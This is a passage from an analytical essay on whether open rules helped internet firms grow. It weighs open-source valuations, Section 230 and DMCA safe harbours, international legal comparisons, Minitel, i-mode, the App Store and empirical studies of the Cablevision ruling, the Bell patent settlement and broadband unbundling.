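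Advocates of open source often cite a much larger saving. In January 2024 Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou published *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School working paper that valued the most widely used programs in two ways. The supply-side value, $4.15 billion, is what it would cost to write all of them once, given the amount of code and what programmers earn. The demand-side value assumes that without open source, every firm using a program would have to write its own version. For all the users the economists could observe, that would cost $8.8 trillion. According to the abstract, which Willison (2024) quotes, 5 percent of the developers created 96 percent of that value.

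The demand-side figure is about 2,100 times the supply-side one because it counts the same programming work again for each firm that uses it. Suppose a program costs $1 million to write and 2,000 firms use it. The demand-side method values it at $2 billion. But if the free version did not exist, a software company could write the program once and sell it to all 2,000 firms for $1,000 each. They would pay $2 million in total, a thousandth of the estimate. A seller without competitors would charge more, and some firms would not buy the program. A commenter in *Harvard study*, an online discussion of the paper, made the same objection: "there are always alternatives".

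Replacement cost can also understate the loss. It covers only firms that exist and use the software, so it omits start-ups whose founders gave up because the licences were too expensive. It excludes what customers gained from services that cheap software made possible. The estimate shows how widely firms use open-source code and how much work went into it, but not how much poorer they would be without it.

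The number is nevertheless cited in the debate about AI. In its July 2026 statement, the Open Source Initiative said that companies would need to spend nearly $9 trillion to rebuild what open source already gives them. That correctly describes the economists' assumption that each firm would write the software separately, but thousands of firms would not each write the same web server. Ramaswamy and Perault call the figure a "price tag", which is less accurate, since no seller could have collected that amount.

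### Why low entry costs might produce more innovation

The legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Barbara van Schewick were interested in services that might never have existed on a different kind of network. In *The Future of Ideas* (2001), Lessig called the internet's protocols a commons, a resource that anyone may use on the same terms. He said the end-to-end design had three consequences. An inventor can launch an application by connecting a computer, without changing the network. The network can carry uses its designers never imagined, because they did not tune it for the existing ones. And its owner has no built-in means of favouring some applications over others. Lessig thought this mattered because established firms have good commercial reasons to turn down inventions that threaten their business. His example was AT&T, which in the 1960s refused to build the packet network proposed by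 the engineer Paul Baran.

Van Schewick's *Internet Architecture and Innovation* (2010) explains how a network's design affects the economics of new applications. If an application requires changes to equipment inside the network, only the network's owner can introduce it, and the owner will do so only if the expected profit covers the cost of the changes. On an end-to-end network, a developer can write a program and run it on an ordinary computer. This makes ideas with small or doubtful returns worth trying, and people without investors can try them. Because users differ and nobody can reliably predict what they will want, van Schewick expects many independent developers to find more valuable applications than one owner would.

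If each idea has a 1 percent chance of becoming a great success, a network owner who tries five has about a 5 percent chance of finding one. If 500 developers try one each, the chance is over 99 percent. Real ideas are less independent than this calculation assumes, because founders copy one another, and an owner with good information might pick better ones. But the owner would have to be far better at picking to make up for so few attempts.

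The design also has drawbacks. Some applications, such as voice calls, work better on a network that gives their packets priority. A network owner who cannot charge for particular applications may also have less reason to invest in faster lines. Van Schewick accepts that limits on network owners can reduce investment, but she thinks the gain in new applications outweighs that loss.

Both theories start from an existing network and existing tools, and explain less about who will pay to maintain them. Gopher's team never had more than six core programmers, who also took turns answering the university's computer help line. They received no extra money as the number of users grew, and one of them recalled that "we were going broke" while people across the internet demanded pictures and faster updates. In a March 1993 letter defending the licence fee, the team wrote that it could not justify putting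 more resources into Gopher during budget cuts unless the university got something in return.

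## Legal protection for sites that host other people's content

With free software and a cheap server, a founder could open a site where strangers posted messages, sold goods or uploaded videos. Some of them would defame people, sell fakes or upload films they did not own, and the victims might sue the site. In the late 1990s the United States greatly reduced this risk. Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that the law helped American firms lead the internet far more than most accounts recognise. Chander was then a law professor at the University of California, Davis, and Google research awards supported his work.

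A start-up's expected legal costs include the damages it may have to pay and the cost of defending lawsuits and preventing them, for instance by hiring people to read every post. Investors also worry about the small chance that a judgment or court order would close the business. Chander imagines a venture capital firm around 2005 considering a site with millions of users and no profits. If a court could hold the company responsible for everything its users copied, he writes, a hundred-million-dollar investment might vanish.

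### Section 230

The investment firm Stratton Oakmont sued the online service Prodigy for $200 million over statements on one of its bulletin boards. In 1995, a New York trial court held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher, as a newspaper would be, because it had advertised its editorial control over the board. Stratton Oakmont later dropped the suit in return for an apology, but the ruling alarmed the young industry because it suggested that a service would be safer if it didn't try to control its users' posts.

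Congress undid the ruling in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under Section 230, a provider or user of an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A second clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A site could now delete some posts without becoming liable for those it missed.

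A service doesn't have to look for harmful posts or answer complaints to qualify for protection under Section 230. But it loses that protection for material it helped create, and the law doesn't affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. In 2018 Congress added an exception for some sex-trafficking cases. The large internet firms have lobbied over changes to Section 230.

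In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court settled how far the protection went. A bookshop or library is normally liable for a defamatory book only if it knows about the defamation and refuses to act. Zeran sued AOL for failing to remove notices that he said defamed him, so the court had to decide whether an online service could be liable on the same basis. It held that Section 230 ruled out this kind of liability too, reasoning that services would otherwise have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", whether or not the messages were defamatory. Other courts followed the ruling.

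The legal scholar Danielle Citron thinks the courts went too far in protecting sites. Chander (2016), in *The First Amendment as Killer App*, quotes her argument that the law's supporters in Congress wanted services to screen out offensive material, as the heading about "Good Samaritan" blocking suggests. Courts could have protected only sites that made an honest effort to do so, but they also protected sites that knew about the material and ignored it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, defends the law in *Section 230* (2025), arguing that users' speech could thrive online only if Congress protected the services that carry it.

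Start-ups probably saved the most money by not having to check what users posted. Software can find indecent words cheaply, but a person has to investigate whether a claim about a restaurant or a former employer is true. Start-ups saved less on lawsuits than the word "immunity" suggests. According to a study that Chander cites, the defence failed about a third of the time and often took a year when it succeeded. But those figures cover only the lawsuits that people brought, and many people with hopeless claims presumably never sued.

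### Notice and takedown for copyright

Copyright liability could have been even more expensive. An American court can award a copyright owner between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At those rates, a site liable for 10,000 songs would owe at least $7.5 million and possibly $1.5 billion. In 1993 a federal court held the operator of a bulletin board liable for his users' infringement and said it did not matter whether he had known of it.

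Internet companies asked Congress for protection. A White House task force called the idea premature in 1995, and the recording industry saw no need for it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 was a compromise that gave copyright owners a ban on devices that break copy protection and gave internet companies Section 512. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the section as protection from monetary liability in exchange for cooperation with copyright owners. The section covers internet access providers, services that make temporary copies of data in transit, hosting sites and search engines.

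The U.S. Code's *Limitations on liability relating to material online* sets the conditions. A hosting site must:

- name an agent to whom copyright owners can send notices;
- remove infringing material promptly after receiving a notice or otherwise learning of it;
- earn nothing directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control;
- have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

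A site can also lose protection by ignoring facts that make the infringement apparent. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls this "red flag" knowledge.

Viacom, a media company, tested these conditions when it sued YouTube in 2007 over videos that users had uploaded. In April 2013 a federal district court ruled that Section 512 protected YouTube even if the company knew in general terms that infringement was widespread on its site. The ruling came six years after the lawsuit began. Google, which had bought YouTube in 2006, could pay the legal fees, but a small company might have run out of money before it won.

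Section 512 let a start-up budget for staff to process notices instead of staff to check every upload. Critics say that sites remove lawful material too readily to keep their protection, which hurts users. The section did not help every new business. Chander lists MP3.com, Aimster, Grokster and Napster among the companies that copyright law destroyed.

### The lack of a general privacy law

Many sites that host users' material for free earn money from advertising, and advertisers pay more when a site knows more about its users. In 1995 the Clinton administration proposed that companies tell users how they would use personal information and ask for consent, but it left this voluntary. Except in a few fields with their own laws, an American company could use personal data largely as it liked, as long as it kept its own promises. Congress did require parental consent for children under 13, and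 sites responded by banning those children. Consumer Reports estimated in 2011 that nearly 7.5 million children under 13 were using Facebook by lying about their age.

A start-up could therefore release a feature first and see whether users objected. In 2006 Facebook introduced its News Feed, which automatically showed people what their friends had been doing on the site. Many users protested, Facebook gave them some controls, and the government took no action. Chander asks whether a European network could have done the same when EU law required "unambiguous" consent to the processing of personal data. The question is reasonable, but he gives no example of a European network that tried and failed.

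The courts made broader privacy rules harder to write. In *U.S. West v. FCC* (1999), which Chander discusses in his later essay, telephone companies challenged a rule that required them to get customers' consent before using customer information for certain purposes. A federal appeals court held that the rule violated the companies' right to free speech, and thought the FCC could have considered letting customers opt out instead.

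A narrow American law from 1988 gives some idea of what a strict privacy law can cost. It forbids video rental services to disclose a customer's rentals without permission and sets damages of at least $2,500 per violation. In 2011 Netflix connected its service to Facebook in 44 of its 45 countries, leaving out the United States. A single violation for each of its roughly 20 million American subscribers would have cost $50 billion, about two and a half times what the company was worth in January 2014. The companies lobbied Congress, which relaxed the law.

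### Chander's comparison with Europe and Asia

Chander argues that American internet firms did so much better than those of other rich countries because Congress, the courts and the Clinton administration deliberately favoured them, in "a kind of cobbled industrial policy". Europe and Asia gave more weight to the people such companies might harm. Silicon Valley's success is usually explained by its universities, its venture capital and the ease with which Californian employees can change jobs. Chander accepts that these help to explain why it outgrew other American regions, but thinks they explain less about why American firms outperformed foreign ones.

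He compares the rules that a website faced in four places:

| | United States | European Union | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation by users | Site immune even after a complaint | Protection for hosts without knowledge, but countries may add duties of care | Site liable if it knew or could have known | Site may have to delete posts even without a complaint |
| Copyright infringement by users | Protection on listed conditions | Similar protection with less certain conditions | Same test as for defamation | Precautions often only reduce liability |
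| Personal data | No general law | General law from 1995 | General law from 2003 | Broad online law from 2001 |

His best example is search engines, which must copy web pages to index them. American courts can excuse new kinds of copying as "fair use", a flexible exception to copyright. Japan had a fixed list of exceptions, and search was not on it until a reform took effect in 2010. Before then, according to Fumi Yamazaki of Google, Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside Japan.

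Japanese programmers faced personal risk too. In 2004, police arrested Isamu Kaneko, a University of Tokyo researcher, for distributing a file-sharing program he had written. A court convicted him in 2006, and the Supreme Court cleared him only in 2011. Another academic said he told his students to release their software overseas.

Chander compares an American and a European lawsuit against eBay over fake goods. An American appeals court largely sided with eBay against the jeweller Tiffany in 2010. In 2011, in a case brought by L'Oréal, the EU's highest court held that a marketplace could lose its protection if it played an active role in the sellers' offers. Chander also repeats British prime minister David Cameron's remark that Google's founders thought they could not have started the company in Britain, but notes that people dispute whether the founders said so.

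### Large firms under stricter laws

The EU adopted its own protection for hosting sites in 2000, four years before Facebook started, so European founders had something like Section 512. It covered defamation as well as copyright. Part of the difference was that European law was less certain. As late as 2008, lawyers were advising that the liability of sites with user content was "an unsettled point of law", and the EU's highest court did not rule out general filtering duties until 2011 and 2012.

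The American laws also mattered less to some of the best-known firms than to others. Amazon began by selling books itself, so its original business did not depend on immunity for what users posted. Google needed permission to copy web pages more than it needed Section 230. YouTube, Facebook and eBay fit Chander's argument much better because users supply most of what those sites offer.

Japan and South Korea are a harder test, since both produced large internet companies under the stricter rules. Chander names Naver and Daum in South Korea and Mixi in Japan, along with StudiVZ in Germany. China also produced large internet companies, under tight state control of online content. Chander replies that the American firms can give local ones some protection, because a government that challenged a local service would also be threatening Google or Facebook. He adds that legal risk made it harder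 for the local firms to raise money and try new features.

The first reply cannot explain how these firms began. South Korea's social network Cyworld opened in 1999, before Facebook existed, and Mixi opened in the same month as Facebook. The legal risk may also have been modest. In 2009 South Korea's Supreme Court held Naver, Daum and two other portals liable for defamatory posts, but the largest award was about $5,700. Chander suggests the portals might have feared many such awards.

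His second reply is more plausible as an explanation of why local firms did not spread abroad. In mid-2011 Facebook had 44.3 percent of the German market, by one measure, and its largest local competitor had 9.5 percent. But social networks become more useful as more people join, and Facebook had a much larger home market. Those advantages might have been enough to put Facebook ahead even under identical laws.

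Google and Yahoo could serve Japanese users from servers abroad, so Japan's copyright law affected where they put their machines more than whether they could compete. A Japanese founder could also rent servers abroad, but was still subject to Japanese courts. Hiroyuki Nishimura paid a company in California $20,000 a month to host his bulletin board, 2channel, and still faced judgments worth millions of dollars.

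Chander says that laws may work differently in different societies and that he has not found "the DNA for economic development". His comparison makes it likely that American law helped firms that relied on users' material, but it does not separate the law's effect from the effects of language, market size and access to capital. The Asian firms are evidence against the strong form of the dependence claim.

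### Investment after the Cablevision ruling

A change within one country allows a more precise test. In *Lost in the Clouds*, Lerner and Rafert (2015) used a copyright dispute over a new video recorder to study investment in cloud computing companies, which store files or run programs for customers on remote machines. Cablevision, a cable company, planned to store each customer's recordings on the company's computers instead of in a box at the customer's home. Television and film companies sued in 2006 and won in the trial court, but an appeals court reversed the decision in August 2008. The reversal suggested that a company storing files at its customers' request was not itself infringing copyright.

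Investors had reason to care about the ruling because record companies had sued Napster's investors as well as the company, and the investors paid an estimated nine-figure sum to settle. Lerner and Rafert collected data on venture capital investments in 243 cloud companies. For each quarter from 2006 to 2010, they calculated cloud companies' share of all venture investment in information technology. They compared the change in that share in the United States with the change in the EU, where the ruling did not apply, to remove growth that would have happened anyway.

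| | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud investment per quarter | $131.0 million | $184.7 million | +41% |
| EU cloud investment per quarter | $7.0 million | $8.9 million | +27% |
| US cloud share of IT investment | 3.2% | 6.3% | +3.2 points |
| EU cloud share of IT investment | 1.2% | 1.8% | +0.6 points |

The American share rose by about 2.6 percentage points more than the European one. Lerner and Rafert estimate that this amounts to roughly $730 million of additional American investment over two and a half years, and other versions of their calculation give up to $1.3 billion.

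Even the lower estimate is larger than the actual dollar increase, which was about $54 million a quarter, or $540 million over the ten quarters. The calculation uses shares of total IT investment, which the figures imply was falling at the time. It therefore assumes that without the ruling, American cloud investment would have dropped to about $112 million a quarter. That is possible, given the financial crisis, but cloud computing was a young and fashionable industry, and investment in it might not have fallen.

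Several further checks suggest that the effect was real. Investment in internet companies in general did not show a similar rise. Among cloud companies, the effect was clear for those that rented out storage or computing platforms, and statistically insignificant for those selling ready-made software, which faced less copyright risk. Investment also rose more in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling was binding, than in the rest of the country. Within two days of the ruling, the shares of 25 listed cloud companies gained between 1.2 and 1.4 percent more than expected from the market's movement.

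The European side of the study is much weaker. It covers only $7 million of investment a quarter, so a few deals could change the result. Lerner and Rafert also report that court rulings against online video recorders reduced cloud investment in France and Germany compared with the rest of the EU. But their data show no French investment in the three years before the French ruling and a little after it, so investment in France rose, though by less than in the rest of the EU.

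The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members included Google and Microsoft, partly funded the study, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011). In a statement published by the group, its president called the research useful to policymakers considering stricter copyright liability. Lerner and Rafert disclose the funding. They do not say whether society gained from the Cablevision ruling, because they could not observe how it affected investment by large corporations or the production of new films and music. They also note that the Supreme Court created new uncertainty in 2014 by ruling against Aereo, a streaming company that had set up in New York to take advantage of the Cablevision decision.

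The ruling is the best evidence here that investors respond when a court reduces a young company's liability, although it concerned neither Section 230 nor Section 512. That evidence supports the weak form of the dependence claim.

### Who paid for the protection

The FCC's exemption of data services from access charges spread the cost thinly over millions of telephone customers, but Section 230 can leave one person with a very large loss. Somebody using a computer in Berlin put a false profile of the actress Christianne Carafano on a dating site, with her home address and telephone number. She sued the site's owner on claims including invasion of privacy and defamation. In 2003 a federal appeals court called the consequences "serious and utterly deplorable" and held that Section 230 barred her claims. She could still have sued whoever wrote the profile, if she could find them.

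In another case, a girl joined MySpace at 13 by claiming to be 18, and a 19-year-old man she met there assaulted her. Her family argued that MySpace should have verified her age, but lost because of Section 230. By contrast, in 1992 a court held the magazine *Soldier of Fortune* liable for millions of dollars over an advertisement that led to a contract killing. An online newspaper that carried the same advertisement would probably have been immune.

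Chander compares these protections to the historian Morton Horwitz's account of how nineteenth-century American judges changed the law to help industry at the expense of the weakest. Film studios and record companies, which are organised, obtained a right to have material removed that the scattered and unorganised victims of online defamation did not get. Chander also points out that most people benefited from new ways to publish and find information.

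Some legal scholars would extend notice and takedown to defamation. YouTube's growth under Section 512 suggests that a site can survive without complete immunity. But false statements are harder to judge than copied films. A site can often compare a film with the original, but it would have to investigate a disputed accusation or, as the court in *Zeran* feared, delete it without checking. A notice-and-takedown rule would not have helped Carafano, because the dating site had removed her profile soon after learning of it.

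Chander leaves open whether the protections should be permanent or should end once the industry is established. Ending them for everyone would not restore the conditions of the 1990s, because the established firms can now afford moderators and lawyers that new competitors often cannot.

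## Whether the firms could have grown without open rules

Chander's comparison of countries casts doubt on the strong form of the dependence claim, because Japan and South Korea had large internet companies under stricter laws. A single clear case of a company of similar type and size that grew without the rule would refute the claim that the rule was necessary, provided nothing else did the same job. That condition matters because a ministry's promise, or an owner's wish to attract customers, can open a network as effectively as a statute.

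Showing that a rule contributed to firms' growth requires comparing how often firms succeed with and without it. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 start-ups become large companies under an open rule and 6 do so without it, with the same capital, customers and technology. The rule was not necessary for a start-up to become large, but it added four large companies per 1,000 start-ups. One success on a closed network, or a list of successes on an open one, is therefore little evidence for or against the weak form of the claim, that open rules contributed.

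### Which rules arrived in time

A rule cannot have helped a company start if the government adopted it afterward. The table shows which rules were in force when each service opened to the public.

| | Amazon (1995) | Netflix by post (1998) | Google (1998) | Facebook (2004) | Netflix streaming (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use of the web's code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telephone companies' duty to sell data transmission to rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for broadband |
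| Section 230 (immunity for users' posts) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 512 (copyright notice and takedown) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| FCC net neutrality orders of 2010 and 2015 | No | No | No | No | No |

The net neutrality orders came too late to help any of these companies start, but may have helped them grow or helped their successors. If net neutrality helped Google or Facebook start, it could only have been through the older duties on telephone companies. Amazon also opened seven months before Congress passed Section 230, and Google incorporated a few weeks before Section 512 became law.

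The older duties were already weakening when Facebook started. The FCC had exempted cable companies in 2002. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had also made local telephone companies rent out the lines themselves. *Unbundling the incumbent*, a study of British broadband by Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2014), notes that the FCC removed broadband from that duty in 2003.

Netflix's streaming service is the hardest case to explain for people who think such rules were necessary. It needed fast home connections, often from cable companies that also sold television. It launched after the telephone companies' broadband duty had lapsed and almost four years before the FCC's first net neutrality order. But the FCC had published four principles of openness in 2005, and in 2008 it ordered Comcast to stop interfering with file-sharing traffic, though a court overturned that order in 2010. Cable companies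 therefore knew that blocking a popular service might bring regulation. That threat may have protected Netflix, but it was much weaker than a rule.

### Companies that grew on partly closed systems

Online businesses have also grown on systems whose owners or governments kept control of important layers. None of the four systems below was completely closed.

| System | Open to outside firms | Under the control of the owner or the state |
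|---|---|---|
| Minitel (France) | Own servers and software, equal treatment on the network, shared billing | Terminals, network, approval of each service |
| i-mode (Japan) | Page format close to the web's, unofficial sites | Handset design, official menu and its billing |
| Apple's App Store | Programming tools, own servers, the internet behind each app | Operating system, distribution, approval of each app |
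| Chinese internet | Internet protocols, free software | Lines, licences for sites, access to foreign sites, content |

The French telephone administration began lending households small terminals called Minitels in the early 1980s. A user dialled a local number and typed a short code, such as 3615 SNCF for the railways, and the exchange opened a connection over a public data network to the company's server. *The Teletel/Minitel System in France* (Hart, 1988) reports that 1.3 million terminals were in use by the end of 1985, all but 158,000 free to the user. The free terminals had cost the state about 1,000 francs ($140) each, or more than 1.1 billion francs in total.

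The administration also handled billing, through a system called Kiosque. It added the charge to the user's telephone bill, kept about 30 percent and paid the rest to the service, so a small firm did not have to collect money from its customers. Kiosque revenue rose from about 10 million francs in the first two months of 1985 to more than 80 million in the last two. By 1996, about 10,000 companies offered almost 26,000 services, according to History of Information's *The Minitel*.

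IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* calls the system "a public platform for private innovation". Firms ran whatever computers they liked, and the network treated all services alike. A firm could sue the administration for arbitrarily excluding a service. But the state had to approve every server, and after the press lobbied, it reserved Kiosque for established publishers, so some founders printed fake newspapers to qualify.

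Britain and Germany had similar systems, Prestel and BTX, in which one organisation ran both the network and the computers that held the content. Both did far worse than Minitel. That favours the weak form of the dependence claim, but France differed in other ways. Hart thought the free terminals were probably the main reason for Minitel's success, while Sutherland (1991), in *Minitel*, considered the Kiosque tariff the most important feature for creating new services.

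Thousands of online businesses started on Minitel without the internet's protocols, but none grew to the scale of Google. Use peaked in 1993, and the simple terminals that had made the system popular were hard to improve. Minitel's best-known entrepreneur, Xavier Niel, made money from chat services on the system and later founded Free, one of France's largest internet providers.

NTT DoCoMo, Japan's largest mobile operator, launched i-mode in February 1999, bringing e-mail and simple web pages to its phones. It told manufacturers what the phones had to do, chose the sites on its official menu, and collected the fees those sites charged, keeping 9 percent as commission. But the pages used a cut-down version of the web's format, and users could visit sites DoCoMo hadn't approved by typing in their addresses. The service had more than 30 million subscribers within about three years.

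Tee and Gawer, of Imperial College London's business school, compared i-mode in Japan with the failed version launched by the Dutch operator KPN. They attribute the difference to industry architecture, meaning how firms divide the work and who can direct whom. DoCoMo could make Japanese manufacturers build phones around its service, whereas KPN, a small operator, had little influence over companies like Nokia. i-mode's mix of open and closed layers did not succeed everywhere, so it cannot fully explain the service's success in Japan.

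Japanese firms such as DeNA and GREE later built large businesses selling mobile games, but neither built a lasting business of similar size abroad. Like Minitel, i-mode is better evidence about how many new firms start than about how very large firms develop.

**The App Store.** Apple opened the iPhone App Store in July 2008, and Uber and Instagram both launched in 2010. Apple reviewed every app and controlled the only official way to install one. No law required it to admit either company. Facebook agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion in April 2012. Uber grew into one of the largest companies of its generation, which shows that a company can become that large without an open platform directly beneath it.

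The lower layers were more open. Instagram's engineers used free software on servers they rented from Amazon, and both apps reached those servers over the internet. Apple's control over phone programs was also looser than the mobile carriers' had been. Wu (2007) listed features that American carriers had blocked, crippled or made difficult to use, and wrote that they forced manufacturers to include "walled garden" internet access. Before the iPhone, a founder with an idea for a phone program often had to persuade the carriers first.

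Apple had its own reason to let developers onto the iPhone. Bresnahan and Greenstein explain in *Mobile Computing* that platforms compete for developers because applications make a platform valuable to users. In 2010, Google's Android was attracting the same developers. Such competition can protect developers without a rule while it lasts, but they have less protection once most customers have settled on one or two platforms.

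The Chinese firms Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, started in 1998, 1999 and 2012. In China, state-owned companies run the internet lines, and the authorities block many foreign services. Sites need government licences and must police what their users post. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance became comparable in size to the American giants without anything like Section 230 or a net neutrality rule, so neither can be necessary for a large internet company.

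China's internet filter probably protected Chinese firms from American competitors after China blocked Facebook in 2009 and Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in 2010. But Alibaba had already beaten eBay, which closed its Chinese site in 2006 even though China hadn't blocked it. ByteDance also succeeded with TikTok abroad, where the filter didn't protect it.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance used the same protocols and much the same free software as American firms, so their growth can't show whether the protocols and software were necessary. Their founders could also study services that others had first tried on more open networks. Tencent's first messaging program, for example, closely followed ICQ, from Israel. Defenders of the strong form can therefore say that closed networks borrowed ideas from open ones, and that nobody has seen what the industry would look like if every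 country had closed its network. Both points are true, but they mean that nothing in actual history could refute the strong form, which makes it of little use to a government choosing a rule.

All four systems let outsiders offer a service to a large number of users on terms they knew in advance. A new firm would be unlikely to grow without that. The requirement is also very loose, since a French ministry, a Japanese telephone company and Apple all met it while keeping a veto.

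### Survivors and rival causes

People pick these cases because the companies succeeded, which is also a flaw in the usual story about Google and Amazon. Every American web start-up of the late 1990s used the same protocols and most failed, so Google's use of them doesn't show how much they helped. Failures are harder to see on closed systems. Uber is well known, but there is no list of the apps that founders never wrote because they expected Apple to refuse them, or of the French services that never launched because their founders could not pass for newspaper publishers.

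Access to capital is the most obvious other explanation for the firms' growth. Lerner and Rafert's data on cloud computing imply that, before the Cablevision ruling, American venture investment in information technology was about seven times the European total. That gap is much larger than any effect they attribute to the ruling. Chinese founders also had access to foreign money. SoftBank of Japan invested in Alibaba in 2000, and the South African company Naspers bought a large stake in Tencent in 2001.

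Market size matters too. The United States and China have produced most of the world's largest internet companies under nearly opposite rules on content, and both have huge home markets where most customers read one language. France had no comparable market for Minitel services.

Defence spending and antitrust are harder to separate from openness. The Defense Department paid for the ARPANET and much of the research behind its protocols. It also relied on Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, which worked on about a thousand military projects during the Second World War. When the government sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from its equipment maker, Western Electric, the department lobbied to keep them together. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license its existing patents to nearly everyone free of charge, including patents on some of the inventions that defence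 money had helped to pay for.

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said that the antitrust suit let the independent semiconductor industry "really get started". He also directly connected Bell Labs' liberal licensing to the departure of the researchers whose new firms started Silicon Valley's growth.

### Freeing Bell's patents

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effects of the free licences. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, 1.3 percent of all those in force in the United States. Bell had been charging royalties of 1 to 6 percent of a product's net sales price. After the settlement, firms could use the inventions for free, but new patents that built on them still had to cite them, so citations give a rough count of later inventions.

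The economists matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners. Each match was from the same year and technology class and had the same number of citations before 1949. If the two groups would have been cited at the same rate without the settlement, any later gap between them was due to it. Citations to the two groups moved together from 1949 to 1954. A gap opened in 1955, after AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing, and closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

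Over five years, citations by other companies rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000 in all. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, but those by large, old companies rose by only about 6 percent. The large companies could probably have negotiated a licence anyway, whereas small firms gained from not having to bargain with Bell.

The economists found the increase only outside telecommunications, although about 42 percent of the patents concerned telephone and telegraph equipment. Western Electric made more than 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment, and Bell's local companies bought from it and refused to connect telephones from anyone else. A competitor could now copy Bell's designs for free but had almost nobody to sell to. In the version published in 2020, the economists report the same split and describe the increase as lasting.

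This design avoids the survivor problem because it includes patents whether or not anyone built on them. However, it does not isolate the effect of openness. The settlement also confined AT&T to telecommunications, so an electronics start-up gained both a free licence and a guarantee that the largest company in the world would not compete with it. Some of the 17 percent may be due to the guarantee.

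The US government broke up the Bell System in 1984, separating the local telephone companies from the rest and requiring them to give all long-distance carriers equal access. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patenting in Bell's fields with patenting in similar fields where Bell had not been active. After the break-up, patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent a year relative to the other fields, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent, or 1,065 extra patents a year. Bell's own patenting fell by about a quarter, but its number of important patents did not fall.

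After the break-up, the local companies could choose their suppliers, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of firms making telephone apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. The FCC orders on outside equipment that Blevins credits were in force well before 1984. Watzinger and Schnitzer find that the break-up added innovation beyond what such orders had achieved.

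Together, the two studies are the best quantitative evidence for the weak form of the dependence claim, but they also qualify it. Free technology helped newcomers that could already reach customers, but had no measurable effect on those that had to go through the monopolist. An increase of 17 or 19 percent is valuable but moderate, and it implies that most of the inventing would have happened anyway.

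### Opening handheld computers

Boudreau (2010), in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, studied owners who opened their systems by choice. Before smartphones, people used handheld computers for calendars, addresses and notes, and the owners of the operating systems differed in how far they let other manufacturers build compatible devices. Boudreau used data on 21 such systems from 1990 to 2004 and distinguished two ways to open a platform. An owner can grant access, letting outside firms build for the platform while the owner keeps control of it, or go further and give up some control of the platform itself.

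Granting access sped up the development of new devices by up to five times, depending on how much access the owner gave and how. Giving up control also helped, but the effect was about a tenth as large. If this holds more generally, most of the benefit comes from letting outsiders in, which an owner can do while keeping control, as Apple does with the App Store.

Owners decide when to open, and they may do so when they already expect demand to grow. That makes a voluntary opening harder to interpret than a court settlement that applied to thousands of patents at once. The study also counts devices rather than companies, so the fivefold increase in handheld models does not measure growth in the number of successful firms.

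Boudreau's other work on the same industry is more favorable to closed systems. In *Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?* (2007), he found that innovations that required changes across the whole system "clearly benefitted from tight, integrated control". In *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance* (2017), he reported that most successful owners opened their platforms to outside developers while still coordinating the whole.

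### Duties on broadband networks

Studies of broadband examine rules closer to those in the internet argument, but they measure connections instead of new internet companies. British regulators made BT, the former state telephone monopoly, open its local exchanges to competitors. Under this policy, called local loop unbundling, a competitor installs its own equipment in the exchange and takes over the copper line to the customer's home. Nardotto and colleagues followed 4,265 exchanges every quarter from December 2005 to December 2009. They compared changes at exchanges that competitors had entered with changes at those they had not, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between towns.

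A competitor's arrival at first raised the share of telephone lines with broadband by about 2.5 percentage points. That advantage shrank by 0.4 points a quarter, so it disappeared after about a year and a half and then turned negative. The economists conclude that unbundling brought broadband sooner but not to more people in the end, since take-up levelled off at around two-thirds of households either way. They are less sure why the later effect was negative, and suggest that crowded exchanges or technical trouble at one competitor may have contributed.

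Unbundling had a clearer effect on quality. In about a million speed tests from 2009, customers of competitors that had taken over BT's lines got connections 18.6 percent faster than BT's own customers did. Competitors that resold a service BT still managed were about 17 percent slower than BT. BT did not raise its speeds in the places that competitors entered. The study has no data on prices, a serious gap because lower prices are one of a regulator's main goals. It also received funding from a university chair sponsored by Orange, one of the competitors.

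The cable company Virgin Media did not have to share its network. Where its cables ran, broadband take-up was about 2 percentage points higher throughout the period, and its connections were 76 percent faster than BT's. A second network thus did more for take-up and speed than the right to share BT's. But cable reached only about half of British premises and was too expensive to extend, so the competition available to the other half came from unbundling.

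Critics of net neutrality say that network owners who cannot charge internet companies will build less. Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues tested this claim on 32 mostly rich countries from 2000 to 2021 in *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks* (2022). They compared the number of new fibre connections in each country before and after it adopted binding rules, allowing for interest rates, wages, competition and other influences. New connections fell by an estimated 22 to 25 percent, with a delay of about a year.

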